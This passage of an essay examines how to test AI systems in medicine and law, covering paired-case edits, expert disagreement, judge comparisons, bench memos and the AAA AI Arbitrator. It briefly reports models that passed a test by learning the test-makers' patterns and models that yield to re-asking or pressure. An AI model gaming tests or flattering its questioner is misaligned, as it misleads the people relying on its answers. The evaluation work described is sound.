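All three models kept the old diagnosis more often than they moved to the right one. Chen and colleagues mainly measure how often a model keeps the old diagnosis, and they conclude that stronger models are more likely to do so. The table gives a reason to doubt that conclusion, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the old diagnosis less often than GPT-5 but was no better at finding the new one. It gave more answers that were wrong in some other way.

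Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96.1 percent as valid. But they were shown the intended diagnoses, and checking a diagnosis is easier than making one. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also two of the three AI judges used to select the pairs, and at least two judges had to agree that the new findings pointed to the new disease. The two models must therefore have accepted many diagnoses that they later failed to reach. Perhaps they can recognise a decisive finding when someone suggests the disease but overlook it otherwise. Or the two diagnoses may be almost equally plausible, since most of each case description still fits the first disease. Giving physicians the same test without the answers could show which explanation is better.

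In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) reversed the task by having six small or older models make the smallest realistic change to an exam question that would make a chosen wrong answer correct. In one question, a patient weighing 50 kg needs a first dose of the blood thinner heparin. The dose is 60 ml per kilogram, times 50 kg, times 0.5 units per ml, or 1,500 units. Asked to make 3,000 units correct, MedGemma 27B, a medical model, doubled the patient's weight. On a question about inflamed bowels, GPT-4o mini changed the patient from a man to a woman, which did not change the correct answer.

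Only 228 of the 900 attempts were valid. MedGemma succeeded 63 percent of the time, although it answered 87 percent of the original questions correctly. The other five models together succeeded about 18 percent of the time. This kind of test is promising because a doctor who can say which fact would have changed her decision understands more than one who can only give the decision. But the researchers used the first alternative on the list as the target, and some targets allow no realistic edit. Another option in the heparin question, 30 units, would be correct only for a patient weighing one kilogram. Some attempts also failed because of their format. No clinician checked the results, and GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, judged most of them.

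### Details that should not matter

Older models had already treated irrelevant findings as significant in script concordance tests. Paired cases can show whether irrelevant details also affect a model's answers when nobody presents them as findings. Gourabathina and colleagues reworded patients' descriptions and also changed or removed the patients' gender. No doctor saw two versions of the same case. Where the doctors' majority answer stayed the same, their accuracy rose by 0.8 points after rewriting, while Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 13 points, and by 16 on whether the patient needed to see a clinician.

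Most of the models were also more likely than the doctors to recommend care that the patient didn't need, and rewording often made this worse. A patient who writes anxiously might therefore get an appointment for a complaint that a calmer patient would be told was minor. The models were old, so the study is better evidence for testing the effect of rewording than for concluding that current models would fail such a test.

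Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi tested whether mentioning a patient's race and sex changed a model's answers to exam questions. They opened each question with a description such as "a 45-year-old Black male" and compared the answer with the one the model gave without it. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, so it stayed the same about 80 percent of the time. But some of the edits also changed a fact that mattered, the patient's age. The researchers' program inserted an age of 45 whenever the question didn't open with an age, even if the patient was a newborn. A model that changed its answer for that reason was right to do so.

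*Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler case. Two patients need the same treatment, which has an 85 percent chance of success for Person A and 82.5 percent for Person B. Success would give each the same number of healthy years. The model is instructed to focus on clinical considerations and rates how strongly it favours each patient. It then receives one more sentence about both patients and answers again.

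Truly empty additions made no systematic difference to any of the four models. The researchers told the models that one patient had an odd case number and the other an even one, said that there was no new clinical information, or just repeated the question. But social details did move the answers. Told that Person B was a primary caregiver and Person A had no dependents, the models shifted towards Person B, and a lower income had a similar effect. (Some people think dependents should count in such a choice, so this fact is immaterial only because the instructions limited the decision to clinical factors.)

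For most of the models, the effect was much larger when they could see their first answer. The caregiver sentence increased GPT-5-mini's rate of choosing Person B by 81 percentage points within one conversation, but by only 2.5 points in separate conversations. The researchers suggest that asking a question again with a new fact implies that the fact should matter. People respond this way too, as when a student changes a correct answer because a teacher asks, "Are you sure?" DeepSeek V4 Flash was the exception, as the effect on its answers was often larger in separate conversations.

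An examiner who ran both versions in one conversation would therefore have measured mainly how GPT-5-mini reacts to being asked twice. Running each version in a separate conversation avoids that problem. But if a hospital will use the system in long conversations where facts arrive one by one, the examiner should also test it that way.

Newer models did better in small follow-up tests. The answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not change in response to the caregiver or income details, even under the conditions that had produced the largest shifts in the older models. The researchers describe these tests as exploratory because they covered only two details and one kind of decision. The results are still a good reason not to assume that a model released in late 2026 has the same faults as older ones. A hospital can check by running a few hundred pairs on the system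 it plans to buy.

### Edits that change too much

A paired-case test works only if the edit changes what the examiner meant to change and nothing else. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) edited intensive-care notes one item at a time, for example by raising a heart rate from 89 to 120. They used a file-comparison program to confirm that nothing else was different, then checked the notes by hand.

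Changing only one fact in a patient's note can make the note describe something impossible. If the note gives a blood pressure of 110 over 75 and the examiner lowers only the first number to 60, the pressure between heartbeats becomes higher than the pressure during them. A good doctor would suspect a typing error, and a system whose answer didn't change might have treated it as an error too. Changing both numbers makes the reading plausible, but then the examiner can't tell which number the system responded to.

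Chen and Cai's criminal cases have the second problem. In one pair, the two versions of a bribery case differ by three added facts, including a go-between and the suspect's voluntary surrender. The surrender brings in an article on lighter punishment, so a model that responded only to the surrender could give the right new answer while ignoring the go-between. Testing a separate copy of the case for each added fact would reveal this.

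### Experts who disagree

The examiner also needs to know the right answers, and experts don't always agree on them. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students decided whether patients could manage at home, should come in or needed tests, with three students judging each case. Their agreement was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two of three students would send a patient to a clinic and one would not, a different three might easily have decided the other way. Some of the system's apparent failures to change its answer would then depend on which students had set the right answers.

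Keeping only the cases on which the experts agree is easy and makes the marking fair, but it removes the difficult cases, in which a patient most needs someone to weigh the particulars. For difficult cases, an examiner could collect more opinions and accept any answer that a reasonable share of the experts gave. The examiner could also mark the direction of the change rather than its size, as Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues did for predictions of death in hospital. Nobody knows exactly how much a faster heartbeat should raise a given patient's risk, but an abnormal value should not make the patient look safer than a normal one.

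Some test-makers decide whether an edit matters without asking experts. *LexFlip* (2026) tests whether automatic measures of legal meaning notice small edits, such as replacing the French word for "must" with the word for "may". The paper asserts that this changes the meaning, and few lawyers would disagree. But skipping the experts would be unsafe for a patient's message, because "I may be pregnant" and "I am pregnant" might both be reasons to hold the renewal.

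People are not perfectly consistent either, so a hospital that demanded perfect consistency from an AI system would be asking for more than it has ever had from its staff. In the MedPerturb study, the students recommended fewer tests and more care at home when an AI had rewritten the cases as conversations or summaries. Those rewrites may have left out or played down some clinical facts, so the students may have had good reason to answer differently, though the models changed their answers less.

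### Practising for the test

Developers can also train a system on paired cases until it passes them without learning what the pairs were meant to teach. The clearest evidence is in *PROSE*, for which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases. The facts in one version of each pair establish a particular charge, and the other version changes one decisive condition so that they no longer do. The researchers trained two small models on most of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Both scored about 99 percent.

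They then gave the trained models a different test of the same ability. Each case came in four versions: with all the facts, with fewer facts but enough to support the charge, with the decisive facts missing, and with only the accusation. The models scored about 50 percent, the same as they would by always answering "guilty". When the evidence was insufficient, they still found the charge established about 95 percent of the time.

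The models had learned something about how the researchers wrote their pairs, perhaps a typical phrase in the edited versions, that was useless elsewhere. Someone who saw only the 99 percent figure would have concluded that the models changed their verdicts for the right reasons. A warning in *LexFlip* applies here too: passing a set of template edits is necessary for legal sensitivity, and developers should not treat the score as a target.

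This is awkward for regulators, who like to publish their standards. Utah could announce that every renewal service must notice a pregnancy and ignore a new job, but it should keep the test messages secret and write new ones for each test. It should also vary how the pregnancy comes up. Some patients could state it outright, others could mention an ultrasound appointment, and some could say nothing until the system asks. A service that only looked for the word "pregnant" would pass the tests in the first group and fail those in the second.

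### Facts nobody thought to vary

A system can respond correctly to every edit in the test and still ignore a fact that the examiner left alone. If no pair concerns kidney disease, the test doesn't show whether the system takes it into account. More pairs help, but single edits can't reveal errors that arise only when facts occur together.

Take the lisinopril label's rule about diabetes and aliskiren. Suppose the examiner starts with a patient who has neither, adds diabetes to one copy and aliskiren to another, and checks whether the system reports the prohibition. It shouldn't in either case, so a system that has never heard of the rule passes both. To test the rule, the examiner needs a fourth version with both facts:

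| Diabetes | Aliskiren | Does the prohibition apply? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even 20 facts give 190 combinations of two, and doctors would have to write and mark the cases for each. Drug labels are a sensible place to start because they list the known dangerous combinations. For the others, the best source is probably the service's record of mistakes. When a pharmacist sends back a renewal because the system overlooked something, the examiner can turn that message into a new pair of cases, one with the overlooked fact and one without it.

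## Who decides which facts matter in a dispute?

A paired-case test needs an answer key, so someone has to decide beforehand which facts should change the answer. For lisinopril, the drug's label identifies many of them. In a lawsuit, the two sides often disagree about which facts should matter, and judges disagree with one another too. If a judge and an AI system respond to different facts, it may be unclear which has misread the case.

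Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School ran into this problem twice. Each time, they gave language models a case that other researchers had already given to US federal judges.

### A war crimes appeal

For *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn slightly altered a real appeal from an international tribunal and wrote briefs that concentrated on one easily understood legal issue. They then gave 32 federal judges 55 minutes each to decide the appeal.

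The files differed in two ways. An earlier ruling (a *precedent*) supported the lower court's decision in some files and weighed against it in others. The defendant was also either sympathetic or unsympathetic, for reasons unrelated to the legal issue. Each judge saw only one version.

The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the lower court's decision, but they upheld it 45 percentage points more often for one defendant than for the other. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would have more influence than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but never the defendant's character.

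In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. As Norton and Rapoport explain, the model worked from the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute. It followed the precedent closely and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was. Law students in an earlier version of the experiment had done much the same.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the language model Claude wrote for them and they edited, GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts but dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

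The results for human judges in this comparison are uncertain. If about 16 judges saw each defendant, a 45-point gap reflects the decisions of roughly seven of them, and the true gap could be between about 15 and 75 points. A study of that size could also easily miss a precedent effect of 20 points. Spamann and Klöhn call their precedent weak, so a judge might have had good legal reasons to give it little weight, and GPT-4o's strong response to it was not necessarily more legally sound.

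### A car accident and two possible laws

The second case depends on the difference between a rule and a standard. A *rule*, such as a speed limit or "stop lisinopril in pregnancy", settles in advance which facts count. A *standard*, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed or "renew if clinically appropriate", leaves the decision-maker to work out which facts count and how much weight each gets.

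Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. The judges had to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska. Klerman and Spamann varied where the accident happened and where both parties lived, which of them was more sympathetic, and whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming uses an old rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota uses a standard, under which the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. When both parties come from the same state, that will ordinarily be their home state:

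| Accident in | Both parties live in | Wyoming court | South Dakota court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas law | ordinarily Nebraska law |
| Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska law | ordinarily Kansas law |

The parties' home state is therefore an immaterial fact in Wyoming and a material one in South Dakota, although the accident is the same.

The judges reached the legally correct result 52 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. With only 61 judges, the rate for federal judges in general could be between about 40 and 65 percent, but even 65 percent is poor. When Posner and Saran gave the case to GPT-5 for a second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, it reached the correct result every time, under both the rule and the standard. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did too, though some other models made errors.

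Posner and Saran define an error as a departure from the law, following the earlier study. They add that under a standard, some departures may be a legitimate use of the discretion it gives a judge. GPT-5's score of 100 percent therefore measures agreement with the most straightforward reading of the law. The score might also partly reflect memory, because Klerman and Spamann had circulated their study since 2021 and it may have been in GPT-5's training data. Testing GPT-5 on a new accident in two other states would rule out memory of the study.

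The conditions may also have put the judges at a disadvantage. Cynthia Norton, the chief judge of a Missouri bankruptcy court, says in a 2025 article with Nancy Rapoport that she reads the briefs, does her own research and discusses the issues with her law clerks. She is often surprised to find herself ruling the other way after hearing the evidence and arguments. A judge alone with a file for 50 minutes can do little of this.

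### Better judge or worse judge?

On one reading of these results, the models understood the cases better than the judges did. A defendant's likeability has no bearing on whether a lower court applied the law of war crimes correctly. A decision-maker who lets it affect the answer makes the same kind of mistake as a doctor influenced by a patient's choice of pharmacy.

Posner and Saran lean toward the other reading, that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength because people can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" after pointing out that the models had decided like law students.

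Most people wouldn't let a law student judge a case, but students lack many things that judges have, such as years of watching witnesses and seeing what happens after a ruling. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that students are unfit to judge because they follow precedent.

Klerman and Spamann's study of a car accident case gives little support to the idea that judges depart from the law wisely. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) published on the blog Conflict of Laws, they report some bias towards plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard. They also found that judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's flexible standard tended to follow the old rule about the place of the accident instead of using their discretion to consider more of the facts.

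In an earlier draft, Klerman and Spamann noted that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. The judges may have done so out of compassion for the injured person, and the evidence favors that explanation, at least in this case. But a legislature that caps damages has already decided that losses above the cap should not count, and a judge who ignores the cap overrules that decision without admitting it.

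Norton's account of judging doesn't fit neatly into either reading. She says that if the law compels a bad result, she will "hold my nose and do it", though she may criticise the rule in a footnote or warn the lawyers beforehand that they should settle. A count of who won would include neither the footnote nor the warning.

### When the law requires attention to the individual

The second reading is much stronger where the law requires the decision-maker to consider the whole person. The clearest example is American capital sentencing law.

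North Carolina once required a death sentence for first-degree murder. James Woodson received it after waiting in a car as a lookout while two other men robbed a shop and the cashier was killed. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court struck the law down. The leading opinion required the sentencer to consider the offender's character and record, and the circumstances of the particular crime, before imposing death.

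Ohio's death penalty law let a judge spare a murderer's life only if the victim had helped bring about the crime, the offender had acted under duress or strong provocation, or mental illness or disability had been the main cause. Sandra Lockett, aged 21, had waited in a car during a robbery in which an accomplice shot a pawnbroker. Her youth and minor role were not on the list. In *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), the US Supreme Court overturned her death sentence. The leading opinion said that the sentencer must be free to consider "any aspect of a defendant's character or record", and any circumstance of the crime, that the defence offers as a reason for mercy.

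GPT-4o tends to note sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. That might be right in an appeal on a point of law, but it would be a legal error at a capital sentencing hearing. In *Eddings v. Oklahoma* (1982), the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because the trial judge believed the law barred him from considering a 16-year-old's violent upbringing. The constitutional duty to consider such facts is weaker outside capital cases, as shown by Eric Loomis's unsuccessful challenge to the use of his risk scores at sentencing.

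These rulings make an answer key hard to write because they require the sentencer to consider a fact but don't specify how it should affect the sentence. A judge may carefully consider evidence of an abusive childhood and still impose a death sentence. If an examiner adds that evidence to one file and the sentence stays the same, the system has not necessarily failed.

An examiner can learn more from many cases than from one. The examiner could write 100 cases that experienced lawyers regard as close, make two copies of each, and add mitigating evidence to one copy. If the evidence never changes the sentence, the system behaves much like North Carolina's statute. If it changes every sentence, however terrible the crime, the system may be reacting to the word "childhood" without weighing the evidence. Between those extremes, the examiner can only check whether the system's sentences fall within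 the range that conscientious judges would give.

### What later experiments found

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the conflict between law and fairness on a much larger scale. Their six experiments used short written cases to compare GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The experiments produced about 50,000 decisions.

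People tended to balance the legal rule against the justice of the outcome, but the models largely ignored justice when the researchers told them to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents changed little. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

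These models could respond to the equities of a case, but the instruction largely determined whether they did. In a court that used such a system, whoever wrote the prompt would decide which facts mattered, perhaps without realising it. Under the Ontario proposal, the other side might at least be able to see the prompt.

Other studies complicate the view that language models are simply formalists. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5. Prestige influenced them less than it influences people, but they showed a stronger *virtuous victim effect*, the tendency to think better of someone's character because that person has been wronged. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), models playing jurors held on to early impressions and favored defendants who had something in common with them. The researchers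 had given those jurors profiles to act out, so some of the favoritism may have come from playing the assigned roles.

*JusticeAxis* (2026), a test from October, separates two ways of getting a judgment wrong, applying a rule too rigidly and using discretion without a legal basis:

| System | Neither fault | Too rigid | Discretion without basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 5% | 4% |
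| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with legal search | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34% | 20% | 45% |

On their own, the three weaker models erred mostly by taking more liberty than the law allows. Giving Qwen a tool for searching legal sources nearly eliminated those errors but did not reduce its formalist ones, where it was too rigid. A court that bought the improved version for its higher score would get a system whose remaining errors were almost all formalist. The percentages also depend on the test-makers' view of how much room the law leaves, because someone had to decide what counted as too rigid.

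Some researchers avoid that choice by using the judges' average as the answer key. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences with the mean sentence that judges gave, though the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct one. Every model came closer to the mean than the judges did, and the researchers suggest that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

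Measuring answers against the judges' average can penalise the most attentive judge. Suppose four judges sentence a robber to six years and a fifth gives him one year, because she noticed on page 40 that an accomplice had threatened to shoot him if he refused. The mean is five years. A model that missed page 40 and answered six would be one year off, while she would be four years off. Agreement with the average is reasonable evidence of consistency, but it can't show whether a judge or model noticed the unusual fact.

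### The question nobody asked

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the question. Spamann and Klöhn's briefs focused on one issue, and Klerman and Spamann's judges knew they had to choose between two states' laws. The prompt for the AI judges in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the facts of the case and then a summary of the legal issue. Real files often contain an issue that nobody has pointed out.

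Judge Scott Schlegel, who sits on a Louisiana appeal court, describes such a file in *The Tool Followed My Instructions. My Clerk Understood the Assignment*. He gave a new matter to an AI tool connected to a legal database and asked for a neutral *bench memo*, the document that prepares a judge for a case. In staged instructions, he told the tool to verify the authorities the parties cited, do its own research, summarise the record and build a timeline before drafting, and not to recommend a result. Schlegel found the memo careful and useful, with no obvious fabrications.

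Then his law clerk came in and said, correctly, "Judge, I think this matter is moot," meaning that events had left the court nothing to decide.

Schlegel admits that he could add a step telling the tool to check for mootness, but he points out that the clerk didn't need one. He also says that he doesn't want a legal tool to go outside its instructions or invent issues, and he designed this one to stay within them. The tool may have been unable to detect the problem, or it may have treated the problem as outside its task. Asking the tool whether anything else in the file could affect the outcome would have helped show which explanation was right.

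It is also a single story, and clerks miss things too. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, are more optimistic about this part of the work. They think AI can be a powerful tool for finding the issues in a case, but expect it to have more trouble choosing the right rule and applying it to the facts, especially when the rule depends on an open term such as "reasonableness".

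Short written cases can't settle the disagreement, because the writer has already picked out the facts that matter, as in a multiple-choice medical exam. In a 600-page file, the decisive fact may appear only once, in the last attachment to a letter about something else.

### A test with the whole file

A better test would start with a complete file and an ordinary assignment. Suppose the lisinopril patient asks a court to order her clinic to release her medical records. Both briefs argue about privacy law. A delivery receipt near the end of the file shows that the clinic sent her all the records she wanted three weeks before, so the court may have nothing left to order. The examiner asks the system for a bench memo on the privacy question and doesn't mention the receipt.

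A second version of the file would be identical except that the receipt covers only half the records. A tool that warns of mootness in every memo would then get no credit for the first version. Other files should contain different hidden problems, such as a missed deadline or a statute that the legislature has since amended, so that a developer can't just add the one missing check to the tool's instructions. Many files should contain no hidden problem. Experienced clerks should work through the same files to show how often a good human reader finds the problem.

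The examiner could give each file to the tool three times, in separate conversations, with a little more help each time:

| Assignment | If the tool first finds the problem here |
|---|---|
| Write a memo on the privacy question | It raises important issues without a prompt |
| Write the memo and raise anything else that could affect the outcome | It can find the issue, but a narrow assignment kept it from doing so |
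| Is this matter moot? | It can answer the question, but someone else has to think of it |

Schlegel's clerk would have passed the first time. A tool that doesn't succeed until the second time may still be useful to a court, since adding a sentence to the assignment is easy. A tool that fails even the third time either can't find the receipt or can't work out what follows from it.

Marking the memos takes more work than marking a choice between Kansas and Nebraska. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested older models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 reached up to 88.4 percent accuracy with document search, but scored only 37 out of 100 on writing a judgment, a task that no system passed. When another language model marked the judgments, its marks differed substantially from the human examiners' marks. Lawyers would therefore have to read at least a good share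 of the memos themselves.

Testers would also need to count false alarms, because a judge who receives a list of 15 possible objections with every memo will soon stop reading the lists. But a tool may find a real problem that the testers missed, so a lawyer who didn't write the file should check whether an unexpected objection is right before anyone marks it as a false alarm.

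## Can questioning reveal whether a person or a system understood the case?

A judge who doubts a clerk's memo can question the clerk about it, and lawyers question witnesses at trial. Courts and doctors also use formal interviews to find out whether people understand their own situation. Questioning can cover facts that nobody thought to put in a written test. But the answers may be fluent but untrue, which is a particular worry with language models.

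### Rational as well as factual understanding

A jury convicted Milton Dusky, a man with schizophrenia, of kidnapping in the 1950s. In *Dusky v. U.S.* (1960), the US Supreme Court held that a competent defendant must be able to consult his lawyer with a reasonable degree of rational understanding and must have "a rational as well as factual understanding of the proceedings against him". A trial judge may not find a defendant competent merely because he knows where he is and remembers some events.

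A defendant might know that the jury decides whether he is guilty and that the judge passes sentence, but believe that both work for the people who have been poisoning his food. He has a factual understanding of their roles, but he can't make a sensible decision about a plea bargain because he is wrong about what is happening in his own case.

Psychologists and lawyers later developed a structured interview for this, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool–Criminal Adjudication (MacCAT-CA). Of its 22 questions, 16 concern an invented case, according to the publisher's description, PAR's *MacCAT-CA*. Two men, Fred and Reggie, fight in a bar, and Fred faces an assault charge. Eight questions test understanding, for example by asking what Fred's lawyer does. If the defendant gets one of these wrong, the interviewer usually explains the answer and asks him to put it in his own words. This helps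 distinguish defendants who never learned how a court works from those who can't understand it.

Another eight questions test reasoning. Some present two facts about the fight and ask which one Fred should tell his lawyer, and why. This is very close to asking which fact is material.

The other six questions concern the defendant's own case. They test *appreciation*, which a guide from Palo Alto University describes as the capacity to apply legal understanding to one's own case, including the capacity to form beliefs about it that are grounded in reality. The interviewer might ask the defendant whether he is more likely to be found guilty than other people facing the same charge. The score depends on whether his reason is plausible. He could plausibly expect an acquittal because the main witness has withdrawn, but not because the judge is secretly his father.

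The validation study, *Psychometric Properties of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool-Criminal Adjudication (MacCAT-CA)*, covered more than 700 defendants. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, people scoring the same interviews agreed at 0.90 for understanding, 0.85 for reasoning and 0.75 for appreciation. Agreement was lowest for appreciation because those questions, which are about the defendant's own case, are also the hardest to mark. The interviewer has to judge whether a belief is reasonable. A defendant who says that the police will lie about him may be deluded, or he may be basing this on past experience with those officers.

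Critics also say that the invented case may show little about whether a defendant can work with his own lawyer, that the interview favours people who express themselves well, and that it has no built-in check for faking. *Evaluating Competency to Stand Trial with Evidence-Based Practice* (2009) examined this interview and two rivals against the *Daubert* guidelines.

### Four abilities needed to consent

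Doctors ask a similar question when a patient accepts or refuses treatment. In 1988 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso proposed four abilities to look for. Suppose a doctor advises the pregnant patient to replace her lisinopril with a safer drug, and she refuses:

| Ability | What the doctor might ask | An answer that would cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing a choice | "What would you like to do?" | She changes her mind every few minutes |
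| Understanding | "Can you tell me what lisinopril could do to the baby?" | She can't, even after two explanations |
| Appreciation | "Could that happen to your baby?" | "No, those warnings are for other women" |
| Reasoning | "How did you decide?" | Her reasons have no connection to her choice |

A refusal alone doesn't show that she lacks any of these abilities. She might understand the risk and refuse because the proposed drug made her seriously ill two years ago, which would be a good reason to find a third drug.

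Appelbaum and Grisso also designed an interview for treatment decisions, which uses the patient's real diagnosis and options throughout. In a trial they published with a colleague in 1997, scorers agreed at 0.99 for understanding, 0.91 for reasoning and 0.87 for appreciation. Appreciation was again the lowest, though all three figures are high. Doctors agree much less without such a structure. When Daniel Marson and his colleagues asked five physicians whether people with mild Alzheimer's disease could consent to treatment, the physicians' agreement was only 0.14, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance.

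The main criticism is that someone can have all four abilities and still decide for reasons that seem to come from an illness. Jacinta Tan and her colleagues interviewed young women with anorexia who mostly scored well, but some cared more about being thin than about staying alive. Some critics would therefore add a test of the patient's values, but doctors might then find patients incapable whenever the patients disagreed with them.

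An examiner can adapt much of this for an AI system. The useful questions are about the patient in the file, because questions about an invented patient would show only that the system knows lisinopril is dangerous in pregnancy, as current models probably do. The teaching step works less well, since a language model can easily rephrase an explanation that is still in the conversation. After explaining the warning, the examiner should ask about something it implies but does not state, such as what to do about the 60 tablets the patient has left.

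### Questions a witness cannot foresee

In cross-examination, unlike an interview with fixed questions, each question can depend on the last answer. Suppose an expert has told the court that lisinopril damaged the baby's kidneys. The opposing lawyer asks when the exposure ended, and the expert says week 22. She asks where that date comes from, and he cites the pharmacy's record of 90 tablets. Then she asks whether he has read the clinic notes, which record that the patient stopped taking the tablets at week ten.

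The expert could have rehearsed a speech about kidneys, but he could not have prepared for every line of questioning about the file. A lawyer can also deliberately include an error in a question, for instance by asking about "the note that she stopped in week twelve". An expert who has read the notes should correct the error.

Cross-examination, which the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", can also make testimony less accurate. In a 2003 experiment by Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne, young children questioned in this style changed many of their earlier answers, including correct ones. Adults are less suggestible, but a nervous expert who is right can still make a worse impression than a confident one who is wrong.

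### Can a lawyer cross-examine a model?

A lawyer can type questions into a program, although some supporters of a strict expert requirement in draft Rule 707 object that a program can't be cross-examined. It can't take an oath or go to prison for perjury, and it is hard to know what its answers show about its understanding of the case.

A language model writes each reply from the text it has been given. If the lawyer starts a new conversation a month after the original analysis, the model normally has no memory of producing it. She can paste the analysis in and ask for the reasons behind it, but the model will then work out a likely explanation from the text, much as a stranger would. In the original conversation, the model can still draw on calculations it made while reading the file, but it may not describe them correctly.

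Starting afresh also has advantages. A human witness can't forget the previous question, but a lawyer can put each question to a fresh copy of the model, change the order, or ask the same thing fifty times. It can also be easier to test what a model understood in the past. In Dusky v. United States, the Supreme Court ordered a new hearing partly because it was hard to determine how competent the defendant had been more than a year earlier. A company can rerun last year's analysis under the original conditions if it has kept the model, its settings and the files the model received, but not if it has replaced the model without keeping a copy.

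Open questions should come first, because a question like "Did you consider that she stopped at week ten?" gives the model the fact it may have missed. Pressure is also a problem because some models, such as GPT-5-mini, overreact to a new detail when they can see their earlier answer. A lawyer who gets a model to withdraw its conclusion after six hostile questions may have shown only that the model yields to pressure.

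The most useful question to ask the model is probably which fact would change its answer. Suppose the reply is that it would no longer identify lisinopril as the cause if the patient had stopped taking it before the second trimester. The lawyer can then run a paired-case test on the stopping date. If the model still identifies lisinopril as the cause when the date is earlier, its account of its reasoning was wrong, and the court can establish this without trusting the model's explanations.

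### An arbitrator that checks what it has read

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that administers private dispute resolution, lets the parties check an AI system's reading of their case. Its "AI Arbitrator" went live in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, it now takes commercial disputes as well. A case goes through these steps:

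1. Each side uploads its arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The system summarises them, and each side can correct the summary of its own material.
3. The system produces a timeline and summaries of the whole case, on which both sides can comment.
4. It analyses the key issues, and a human arbitrator reviews the analysis.
5. It drafts an award, which the human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite before signing.

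In the American Arbitration Association's *MAICON 2025 Highlights*, its president Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, describes the second step. The system lists a party's claims, what the party has to prove for each, the supporting evidence and the law, followed by the question "Did I get that right?" McCormack thinks this could transform how people feel about the process. She cites research showing that people accept bad news more readily when they feel heard, and recalls parties who complained that an appeal court had never ruled on their third issue.

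Suppose a roofing company claims a final payment of $60,000. The building's owner replies that the work was three weeks late and that the contract deducts $1,000 for each day late. But the owner had agreed to the delay in an email. If the system's summary omits the email, the roofer can say so. Letting the parties check the summary therefore catches documents that the system overlooked or misread, but few courts offer anything like this.

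The system could still summarise the email accurately and then deduct $21,000 for the delay. The parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft, so the roofer would learn of the deduction only from the award. After that, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) allow the arbitrator to correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. The human arbitrator would therefore have to catch the mistake before issuing the award, which is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

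Showing both sides the draft analysis would let the roofer catch the mistake. Some California judges already publish tentative rulings before a hearing. The losing side would no doubt try to reargue everything, which would take time and money, but the association could limit comments to facts in the file that the analysis left out.

Few results are available. The system had not issued an award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The American Arbitration Association does not appear to have published a count of awards since. It advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 percent and cases that finish 20 to 25 percent faster, but its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave nearly the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing.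 The association has also said that cases can take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75 (Bloomberg Government, *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*), which looks like a bigger time saving. None of these figures measures whether the awards are correct.

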